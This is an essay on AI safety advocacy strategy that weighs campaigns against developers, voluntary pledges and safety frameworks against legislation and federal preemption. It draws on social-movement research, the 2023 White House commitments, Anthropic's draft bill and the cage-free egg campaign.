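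The same logic poses a problem for AI safety. The developer most likely to give in to a campaign for outside testing is probably one that already does some, while a weakest-builder risk may come from a careless company with no famous brand and no interest in praise. Campaigners could instead press the investors, data centres and model hosts that such a company needs, as RAN pressed banks to stop financing damaging projects.

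A company that has conceded has a reason to want its rivals to concede too, because it now has higher costs than they do. After Citigroup accepted RAN's demands, its chief executive offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the next two targets, and urge them to do the same, and RAN accepted the offer. Winning one campaign can therefore make the next one easier, which partly offsets the competition problem.

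The threat has to be believable, but carrying it out against a company that never gives in costs campaigners money they can't recover. RAN expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year. It once campaigned against two Mitsubishi companies for eight years, although it could see early on that it was unlikely to change much. The campaign was still useful because it showed the next target that RAN would persist.

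Companies can also act before anyone threatens them. In a worked example, Baron and Diermeier find that a company with probability p of giving in to a campaign can avoid it by volunteering p/2 of the change that the campaigners would otherwise demand. A company with an 80 percent chance of giving in would need to make only 40 percent of the change. This may be why companies announce modest safety policies that nobody has yet forced on them. The deal works only if the campaigners can be trusted to leave the company alone afterwards, and a different group may still demand the rest.

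This doesn't mean the campaigners are right. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, model campaigns that work by damaging a company's reputation, and find that they can leave society worse off as well as better off. Campaigns help most when the harm is serious, prevention is cheap and the campaigners don't care so much about their cause that they push the company to overspend on it. A campaign that only moves money from a company to other people counts as a loss in the model, though a measure that gave more weight to poor people's gains could reverse that. For instance, after years of campaigning against sweatshops, wages at Indonesian suppliers to brands such as Nike rose 30 percent relative to those at domestic manufacturers. Unlike campaigners, legislators have to answer to voters for the demands they make of companies.

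### Boycotts and bad publicity

Brayden King, who studies how social movements affect companies, found little sign that boycotts work by reducing sales. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," he says in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* People buy from habit, and those who join a boycott may never have been customers, such as vegetarians who boycott KFC.

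Boycotts still get results fairly often. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites estimates from past studies, including King's own, that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In 2001, for example, Toyota withdrew an advertisement that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had condemned as a racial stereotype, and said it would increase its spending on minority businesses by 35 percent.

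That 25 percent estimate applies only to prominent boycotts. King's data cover 133 American boycotts between 1990 and 2005, each reported in at least one of five national newspapers. If newspapers didn't report nine out of ten boycotts, and the unreported ones won nothing, the success rate for all boycotts would be 2.5 percent.

The damage seems to come through reputation. Companies' share prices fell by an average of half a percent after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7 percent for each further day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). For a company worth $50 billion, 0.7 percent is $350 million. King left out days with other major company news, such as earnings reports. Even so, journalists may write more about a boycott when a company is already in trouble, in which case the coverage didn't cause all of the fall.

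Boycotts got more newspaper coverage when they involved established organisations, public demonstrations or celebrity supporters, but none of these had a detectable effect on the initial change in the company's share price. Boycotts of the most admired companies drew 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked ones, although a good reputation protected the share price at first. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Brayden King*, a summary of King's research, reports that the companies most likely to concede had recently lost some of their reputation and were getting a lot of bad press. It also reports that boycotted companies make more public claims about their good works, which costs them much less than conceding.

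On this evidence, frontier developers look like promising targets, because journalists write about them constantly and people who disapprove of one chatbot can quickly switch to another. But King studied publicly traded companies, and a private company has no daily share price to fall, though it still has to recruit staff and raise money. In 2017 he also wondered whether boycotts had become so common that each one got too little attention to matter.

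### Whether radicals help moderates

Movements usually include groups that disagree about how far to go. The radical flank effect is the idea that an extreme group makes a moderate one more acceptable. The opposite is also plausible, since people may blame the whole movement for what its most extreme members do.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the experiment on animal rights, participants first read about a group whose goals and tactics the researchers varied. The group wanted either better farms or an end to all use of animals for food, and it either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails on meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group that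 held demonstrations against factory farming.

Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group had used radical tactics. Support was also higher in the second experiment, on climate change, where the average rose from 69.3 to 73.2. The difference was small in both experiments, at about 0.14 standard deviations. The radical group lost a good deal of support by using those tactics.

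In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand made no clear difference to support for the moderates, although people did identify with the moderates somewhat more. This is evidence against the theory that groups demanding a complete ban on AI make a request for audits look reasonable. The experiment suggests that people compare what groups do more than what they ask for.

Even the effect of tactics is uncertain. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which the researchers say probably encouraged them to contrast the two. A later preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found that extreme protests did not benefit a moderate climate group. They also reduced people's willingness to join the movement and their support for policies such as a carbon tax. If that is right, extreme protests could reduce support for the laws a movement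 wants without helping its moderates. Neither study tested how a company's managers respond, which matters most for changing what builders choose to make. Managers might settle with a moderate group because they fear the radical one, or they might refuse to deal with anyone in the movement.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues' study of AI disputes shows how companies and public bodies respond when people challenge them. The researchers searched a database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", which gave 296 results, and added cases from news reports and two earlier academic collections. They ended up with 87 candidates and kept the 43 in which identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable institution.

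They found six kinds of response, and an institution could use several in the same dispute.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada said its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions |
| Deny or play down the harm | The robotaxi company Cruise at first left out of its report to California regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restrict who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it |
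| Defend the system | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called an algorithm that graded British students "robust" |
| Keep the evidence secret | Idaho called its formula for disabled people's care budgets a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a fine and continued the disputed practice in the meantime |

Five factors seemed to affect the outcome: how concrete the harm was and whether people could trace it to someone, how broad and visible the coalition was, how much the institution would lose by changing, whether anyone could enforce a decision, and how the challengers framed their demand. Strength in one didn't make up for weakness in another. Authors who accused Anthropic of training on pirated books could rely on American copyright law, and won a $1.5 billion settlement. Several European regulators fined Clearview AI over its use of people's data, but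 the company had no office or assets in Europe and has largely avoided paying.

Four disputes ended the year they began, including those over the British grading algorithm and a hospital's formula for allocating Covid-19 vaccines. In each, the harm was immediate, people knew which institution had caused it, and the institution had an easy alternative.

The Idaho dispute had none of these advantages. When the state refused to reveal its formula, the people whose care had been cut argued instead that they had been denied a fair chance to challenge the cuts. They won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but by 2026 the state still hadn't fully put it in place.

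A demand that developers let outsiders test models before release has more in common with the cases that stalled. One was the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its signatories were famous, but the harm it warned of was still a forecast, and the demand threatened the industry's main business. Pi and colleagues suggest that in such cases campaigners may get further by first collecting evidence and securing procedural rights. OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has since given campaigners a concrete harm with a known culprit, but the companies still have no cheap alternative to releasing models.

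The share of wins among the 43 cases can't be treated as a success rate. The researchers looked for well-documented, high-impact cases, and one of their sources had collected decisions to discontinue algorithmic systems, which are successes almost by definition. They also stopped adding cases when they no longer learned anything new from them, so the sample shows the variety of disputes but not how common each kind is. They probably would never have heard about a complaint that a company quietly ignored or fixed.

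### The promises of 2023

When outside pressure works, companies make promises. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They checked whether each of the 16 companies had published evidence of meeting each indicator. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

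Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Each company was scored on three indicators, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned about eight of 15 possible points.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights perfectly but said nothing about it would get zero, even though it might have good security reasons for staying silent. The companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. Some of the signatories mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The evidence ends in December 2024, so the scores don't show how the companies behave now.

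High scores don't show that the promises worked, either. The six best performers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which are also the companies with the most money and the most safety staff. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do such testing. Measuring what the promises changed requires knowing what each company would have done without them, and the White House set up no way to find out.

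The wording also made it easier for companies to keep the promises without changing much. The July version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best one. So none of the commitments applied to a weaker model, even if someone found a dangerous use for it.

### What the safety frameworks promise

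The safety frameworks that developers promised in Seoul in 2024 are longer and more detailed than the White House commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of the frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent.

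This 18 percent and the 53 percent for the White House commitments measure different things, so the gap isn't evidence that companies got worse. Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had shown that they did what they promised, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how much the companies had promised. The low scores also partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from. Comparing the developers with each other is more useful. A company that adopted the best practice in the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most developers could promise much more without inventing new practices.

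The frameworks are weakest on who can block a decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. On major decisions such as pausing development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several measure risk relative to competitors, so if every developer lowers its standards a little, each can still say it has followed its policy. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge two months after the evaluation, it did explain why, but its 34 percent score is for the earlier version.

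Vague wording now has a legal advantage too. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to pause "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to pause when a model passes a stated test. Unless regulators also set minimum requirements for frameworks, the law could penalise the developers that commit to the most.

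Coggins and colleagues looked more closely at OpenAI's April 2025 framework, sorting its provisions by how strongly they push somebody to act, from allowing an action to requiring it. The framework contains requests to test for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. They concluded that none of these tests is mandatory. The chief executive appoints the safety advisers, sets the testing budget, and can act without waiting for advice. The board's safety committee can review these decisions.

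The method counts something as a "demand" only if nobody can work around it, as a locked door demands a key. Almost any company policy would fail this standard, because a document can't physically stop a chief executive. The more informative finding is that many of the decisions rest with one person, who also has to answer to investors when a release is late.

The newest evaluation, the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, found some of the same gaps, such as a lack of independent audits, even after five leading developers had updated their policies.

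### The White House Accord

The White House got another set of promises on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what they called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would appoint somebody to oversee it.

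This goes further than the 2023 commitments by letting an auditor check facts that a company doesn't publish. But the accord has no legal force. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored its auditor would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but it would not be fined.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that protects American consumers, could supply part of the missing enforcement. US law bars companies from deceiving their customers, and the FTC has long applied this to broken promises about privacy. In 2012 it settled a case accusing Facebook of sharing information after telling users they could keep it private. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had violated the settlement, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. A developer that falsely told customers an outsider had audited its model would run a similar risk.

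The argument works much better for statements of fact than for plans. The FTC has to show that a claim was misleading and that it mattered to customers, which is difficult if the claim was that the company takes safety seriously. A company can also withdraw a policy before acting against it, as Google did with its pledge on AI weapons. And the FTC chooses its cases, so enforcement of a promise companies made to one administration may depend on the priorities of the next.

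### Making a pledge hard to break

Campaigners often spend years getting a company to promise something and then let the company choose the wording, which deserves as much attention as the campaign. "We will use external testing where appropriate" commits a company to almost nothing. Anyone can tell whether a company has kept a more specific promise, such as "From 1 March 2027 we will release no new frontier model until a tester from the published list has had 20 working days of access, and we will publish the tester's summary on the day of release."

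A deadline matters because without one a company can say for years that it is still working on the problem. At the Seoul summit, developers promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several did so in the week before it. The deadline got them to publish, but the documents could still contain little of substance because the pledge left most of the content to the companies.

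Outside verification makes it easier to notice when a company breaks a commitment. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report, six months after making a commitment, what they did about each part of it and whether they changed anything as a result. An auditor with access to internal records would be even better, particularly for security practices that a company shouldn't publish.

Finally, as with a law, breaking the pledge has to cost more than keeping it. Suppose Halden could earn €100 million by skipping a promised test. If outsiders have a 20 percent chance of finding out, and the bad publicity would cost €50 million, its expected loss is €10 million. If an auditor raises the chance to 80 percent, the expected loss rises to €40 million, which is still less than the €100 million gain. If Halden has also signed contracts that require it to pay its customers €150 million for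 a breach, the expected loss becomes €160 million, so it runs the test.

Contracts can bind a company even against strong internal pressure. Pi and colleagues report that Google's agreement with the Israeli government prevents it from withdrawing its services, which is one reason its employees' protests failed. Campaigners could also use contracts, by getting large customers to require outside testing in theirs.

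However, stronger pledges attract fewer signatures. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,000 garment workers, over 70 companies, mostly European, signed a legally binding agreement on factory safety. Most American retailers instead joined a separate scheme without legal force, as Abito and colleagues describe. An advocate who insists on a binding pledge from AI developers should expect a similar split, and the most careless developers are likely to choose the weaker scheme or neither.

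## How the two routes help and hinder each other

A company deciding whether to accept outside testing has to consider the campaigners who could damage its reputation and the officials who could order the tests. Campaigners and officials also affect each other. A campaign can lead to a law, but it can also make a law look unnecessary by winning a pledge.

### A company, campaigners and a regulator

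Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model this as a game with three players who can act at any time:

- The company can regulate itself. This ends the game, and the company can't change its mind later.
- The regulator can impose the same change by law. This also ends the game, but inspections and paperwork make it more expensive for both the regulator and the company.
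- The campaigners can start a boycott and call it off, but they can't force the company to change.

A boycott hurts both sides, and each continues in the hope that the other will give up first. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink an old oil storage facility, and sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 percent. Shell gave in after two months. Nestlé held out for years against boycotts over its marketing of baby formula, but India effectively banned its promotions in 2003.

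With only a company and a regulator, each would rather wait if it expects the other to act. The regulator prefers the company to do the work, and the company prefers to do nothing unless a law is likely. Neither can therefore follow a predictable plan. In equilibrium each acts at random, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between acting and waiting:

> company's rate of self-regulation = r × (s – q) / q
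> regulator's rate of regulation = r × c / k

Here r is the yearly discount rate, c is the yearly cost of self-regulation to the company, and k is the extra cost to the company if the change comes by law. The regulator values the change at s a year and pays q a year to enforce it.

Suppose outside testing would cost Halden AI €120 million a year, and a legal requirement would add €60 million in paperwork costs. The regulator values testing at €90 million a year and would pay €30 million to enforce the requirement. With a discount rate of 10 percent, Halden starts testing voluntarily at a rate of 0.2 a year, and the regulator requires it at the same rate. Testing then starts after two and a half years on average, and Halden and the regulator are equally likely to act first.

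If enforcement costs the regulator €60 million instead, Halden's rate falls to 0.05. The average wait rises to four years, and the chance that testing eventually comes by law rises from 50 to 80 percent. A law becomes more likely even though regulating is now less attractive to the regulator, because Halden volunteers less often when it knows the regulator is more willing to wait.

The central result is about who benefits when a company can regulate itself. In the table, a company that "cannot" regulate itself has no way to make a promise that anyone would believe.

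| | Halden cannot regulate itself | Halden can regulate itself |
|---|---|---|
| **No regulator** | A boycott would achieve nothing, so Halden pays nothing and campaigners gain nothing | Once a boycott starts, Halden expects to lose the equivalent of €120 million a year, and campaigners may win |
| **Active regulator** | The regulator acts at once. Halden pays €180 million a year, and campaigners get the full benefit | Halden expects to lose the equivalent of €120 million a year, and delay costs campaigners a fifth of the benefit |

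A company's ability to regulate itself hurts the company and helps campaigners when there is no regulator, because it gives campaigners something to win. An active regulator reverses both effects, because it delays acting in the hope of a cheaper solution.

A regulator also changes the purpose of a boycott. In the model, the company volunteers at the same rate with or without a boycott, but the regulator acts faster during one, so campaigners boycott the company to get a law. They also give up sooner, because they have less to gain from continuing if a law may come anyway.

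In the model, self-regulation lasts and achieves as much as a law. But Google withdrew its pledge on AI weapons, and Egorov and Harstad (2013), an earlier version of the paper, noted that Nestlé sometimes made small concessions and then went back on them. If a promise achieves half as much as a law, campaigners lose far more than a fifth when the regulator waits for a promise. The regulator in the model can also act at any time, which is much truer of the European Commission than of the US Congress. An American campaigner who wants a federal law is often closer to the top row of the table.

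### Promises that make a law look unnecessary

The game assumes that officials hold back when they expect companies to act. Voters and activists might do the same, and companies could then forestall a law by doing a little voluntarily. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this on voters, activists and government officials in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), using survey experiments about voluntary environmental programmes.

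Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This is a problem for campaigners because the easiest way to get every company to sign is to ask for very little. A weak pledge that every company signs could therefore do more to prevent a law than a demanding one that only the most careful companies sign.

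The experiments measured what people wanted after reading about a programme, but legislators also hear from lobbyists and their own voters. A related study suggests that forestalling isn't inevitable. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019) that people supported a carbon tax less after hearing about a policy that enrolled households in green energy by default. Telling people how little the default would achieve helped restore support for the tax without making the default less popular. Campaigners who win a pledge should therefore say publicly how much of the problem remains.

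A pledge can still be worth having even if it makes a law less likely. Suppose a testing law would remove 50 percent of some danger and has a 30 percent chance of passing, for an expected reduction of 15 percent. A voluntary pledge would remove 8 percent until a law replaced it. If p is the law's chance of passing once the pledge exists, campaigners should accept the pledge when

> 8 × (1 – p) + 50 × p > 15, which means p > 1/6

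So the pledge is worth accepting unless it lowers the law's chance of passing from 30 percent to below about 17 percent. If the law had no real chance anyway, even a weak pledge would be a gain.

AI was still a major issue for voters five weeks after the White House Accord of September 2026. The accord had wide participation and no legal force, so it looks like the kind of promise that should forestall a law. But the attack on Hugging Face that summer may have mattered more to voters than the accord's six signatures.

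### How a company's practice becomes law

Voluntary action can also make a law more likely. Anthropic's safety framework of September 2023 was the first, and the Seoul pledge spread the practice in 2024. In July 2025 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI committed its signatories to writing a framework, and that September California's SB 53 required the largest developers by law to publish one. Crowell & Moring report that members of both parties in Congress now support bills to make such frameworks compulsory nationally.

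A working example makes it easier to legislate. Legislators can describe an existing practice instead of inventing one, and opponents can't easily call it impossible. Officials can read a dozen real frameworks before deciding what to check. Companies that already follow the practice may also switch from opposing a law to supporting it. If Halden spends €20 million a year on testing and its rival spends nothing, a law that requires testing costs Halden almost nothing extra and removes the rival's €20 million advantage.

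The frameworks came before the laws but didn't necessarily cause them. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required written safety protocols, and its sponsor introduced it in early 2024, when only a few companies had published any. Legislators might have thought of requiring safety documents anyway. But without existing frameworks, the companies could have argued much more convincingly that nobody knew how to write such documents.

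A law based on current practice can also make a weak practice permanent. SB 53 lets developers decide most of what goes in their frameworks, and most existing frameworks promise much less than they could. Developers now have to write a framework if they don't have one, but they have little legal reason to improve a poor one. If legislators believe they have dealt with the problem, they may not return to it for years.

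### Cage-free eggs

American campaigners for farm animals have used both routes to change egg production for almost two decades. In the 2000s nearly all the country's laying hens lived in battery cages, which gave each bird less space than a sheet of letter paper. In 2008 Californians voted for a law requiring that, from 2015, hens have room to turn around and spread their wings. The legislature later extended the requirement to eggs from other states.

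In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States and United Egg Producers, the main trade group for egg farmers, stopped fighting each other and asked Congress for a national law. It would have given hens roughly twice as much space, in larger cages with perches and nest boxes, phased in over at least 15 years. It would also have overridden state laws. Beef and pork producers opposed the bill because they feared their own farms would be regulated next, and Congress never passed it.

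The bill's defeat may have helped campaigners. Under the bill, farmers would have spent billions of dollars on the larger cages, and no state could have required them to remove cages altogether. Campaigners instead pressed companies that buy eggs. In September 2015, McDonald's pledged to use only cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years. Walmart made a similar pledge in 2016, and by the end of that year around 200 companies had done the same.

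Massachusetts voters then approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens in 2016, and California voters approved a stricter law in 2018. About ten states now have such rules, though some took effect only recently and others are still being phased in. In Colorado, egg producers supported a bill in 2020 after campaigners threatened to put the question to voters.

The share of hens that live outside cages has risen a great deal, according to approximate figures from the industry and the US Department of Agriculture.

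| Year | Cage-free share of laying hens | Stage of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4% | California's first vote has passed but isn't in force |
| 2016 | 12% | Most large companies have just made their pledges |
| 2020 | 28% | Several states have passed sales bans, mostly not in force |
| 2024 | 40% | California's ban has been in force for over two years |

Companies have kept their pledges unevenly. McDonald's said it had reached its American target by early 2024, almost two years ahead of schedule, while the supermarket chain Kroger lowered its target from 100 percent to about 70 percent by 2030. The Department of Agriculture estimated that meeting every pledge would take more than 200 million cage-free hens, or about two-thirds of the flock. In 2024, a year before most of the deadlines, there were around 120 million, some of them kept cage-free because of state laws or because shoppers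 already bought cage-free eggs.

Credit for the 40 percent is hard to divide between pledges and laws. The ten states with these laws contain about 27 percent of Americans, so if people eat similar numbers of eggs everywhere, the laws directly require at most about 27 percent of eggs to be cage-free. The pledges may not have caused all of the other 13 points, because some shoppers bought cage-free eggs before there were any pledges, and a farmer who rebuilds a barn to sell to California can also sell to Texas. The laws may not have caused all of the 27 points either, because many supermarkets in those states had already promised to switch.

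The bans may have contributed to the growth between 2016 and 2020 even though most of them took effect later, because farmers were building barns that last for decades and knew which laws were coming. Pledges probably made the laws easier to pass, since supermarkets and restaurants had less reason to oppose them, and the laws made it impossible to abandon the pledges in some large markets. Nobody can observe what would have happened with only the pledges or only the laws.

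This case therefore supports using both routes but doesn't show which one works better. It is also an easier case than AI, because anyone who visits a barn can see whether it has cages, and a farm that keeps its cages doesn't cancel out the benefit to hens on other farms.

### Companies that ask for a law

When egg farmers and campaigners went to Congress together, the farmers wanted one national rule instead of many state ones. AI companies now make similar requests. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Anthropic went further and wrote a bill, which it circulated privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October.

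Anthropic's draft would make developers test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Independent evaluators would have to review each developer and its models, which California and New York don't require. The draft builds on a framework Anthropic published in June. That framework would cover only developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

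The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster, meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

On the public-interest reading, Anthropic is asking for rules that it thinks everyone needs and that it can't follow alone without falling behind. The draft would bind Anthropic too, and a company spokesperson said it would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Requiring a judge's approval could also be a sensible protection against officials who dislike a company. The Trump administration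 banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

The other reading is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules or the regulator to serve itself. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and benefit from it. A company can gain from a strict law that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or from a weak law that protects it from a stricter one. The strict-law explanation fits Anthropic's draft poorly if the bill keeps the thresholds from its June framework, because small rivals would be exempt.

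Critics mostly accuse Anthropic of wanting a weak law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the main rival bill in the House:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act has standards for them.
- A judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving it available.
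- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, loss of containment and AI that automates AI research. But he worries that a weak law passed now would use up the policy window and prevent a stronger law from passing.

The rules for evaluators matter most to an advocate of outside testing. The draft would let developers choose and pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Evidence from pollution auditing supports him. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally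 chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings, false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the factories polluted less. If AI evaluators respond similarly, whether an audit law achieves much could depend on who hires them.

A company can support a law both to benefit the public and to gain an advantage over its rivals, and its motives are hard to observe. In 2009 Philip Morris supported a law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Health groups supported it too, while rival tobacco companies complained that its limits on advertising would protect the market leader. The law could both reduce smoking and help Philip Morris.

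Some evidence can still help separate the two readings. A company's private requests are more informative than its speeches. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should consider licensing powerful AI models. A month later Time reported that OpenAI had earlier lobbied EU officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. Anthropic's draft is also useful evidence, because the company didn't expect the public to read it. The draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which counts against Anthropic. But Bullock, who criticised the audit rules, also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done.

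A company's response to a stricter bill also helps show why it wants a law. If its main reason is safety, it should support a stricter bill that has a real chance of passing, or at least not work against it. OpenAI's record is mixed. It opposed SB 1047 but later asked California for stricter rules, while its president helped to fund a group that wants light regulation.

Finally, if Anthropic could comply with its own bill without changing anything, the bill would mostly restrain its rivals and the states.

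Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The new text will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants than the apology, especially if it also changes the rules for evaluators and judges, which Anthropic has only suggested it might address in later proposals.

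### One national rule or many state ones

The wording would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

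Federal preemption can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than federal law does, or a floor, which stops them from requiring less. The FRONTIER Act began as a ceiling. A June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the same three areas as Anthropic's draft. On 19 November Trahan proposed a floor instead, which would leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She has not yet released the full text.

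The technology industry wants a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at a panel on 1 December that states could define the same products differently and impose conflicting requirements. Some states already require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information that could prove those ages. He thinks the costs fall hardest on smaller businesses, which may leave a state as a result (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

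This concern is reasonable for AI products in general. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The concern is less convincing for frontier safety rules, which mostly exempt small companies and are similar in California, New York and Illinois. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

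Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has passed nothing, and that states can try different approaches and copy the ones that work. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who spoke on the same panel as Schruers. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and let the states handle matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

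The federal government can stop a state law without preempting it, as Fiefia learned in Utah. His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A committee in Utah's lower house passed it without dissent, but the White House then called it "unfixable" in a letter to a Senate leader, and it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later unseated a state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

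Lawsuits can have a similar effect, even without a win in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

A federal law would add little coverage of frontier developers. Most of the leading American companies are based in California or do business there, so California's law already reaches nearly all of them. A federal law could bring more money, better technical staff and access to classified information about threats. But if it barred states from setting stricter rules, they could no longer turn better voluntary practices into law, as California did with safety frameworks. A federal law that was stronger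 than every state law when it passed could then be weaker than the laws those states would have had three years later.

The November elections gave supporters of state regulation more to lose from a federal ceiling on state rules. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress, and report that Democrats gained full control of six more state governments. The prospect of more state laws also gives companies more reason to accept a federal law in exchange for preemption. Advocates could use this to ask for mandatory outside testing, but they would give up future state laws in return for a federal law that Congress may not update.

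A floor avoids most of that trade, but it gives the industry much less of what it wants. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". If one state requires an annual audit and the federal law requires continuous monitoring, either could count as stricter. Companies would probably ask a judge to decide, and until the judge ruled they wouldn't know which rules to follow.

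## Choosing a route in AI safety advocacy

A small advocacy group can't brief legislators, organise protests and place staff inside companies all at once. The four-factor formula can help it choose, if only by showing which guesses matter most. Suppose the group wants frontier developers to accept outside testing. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Factor | Law route | Builder route |
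|---|---|---|
| Probability that the argument wins | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Coverage | 1 | 0.4 |
| Compliance | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Risk reduction where complied with | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Expected effect** | **0.04** | **0.05** |

On these numbers the builder route is slightly better, because it removes an expected 5 percent of the danger and the law removes 4 percent. One different guess could reverse this. The law would come out ahead if its chance of passing were above 12.5 percent:

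> 0.05 / (1 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125

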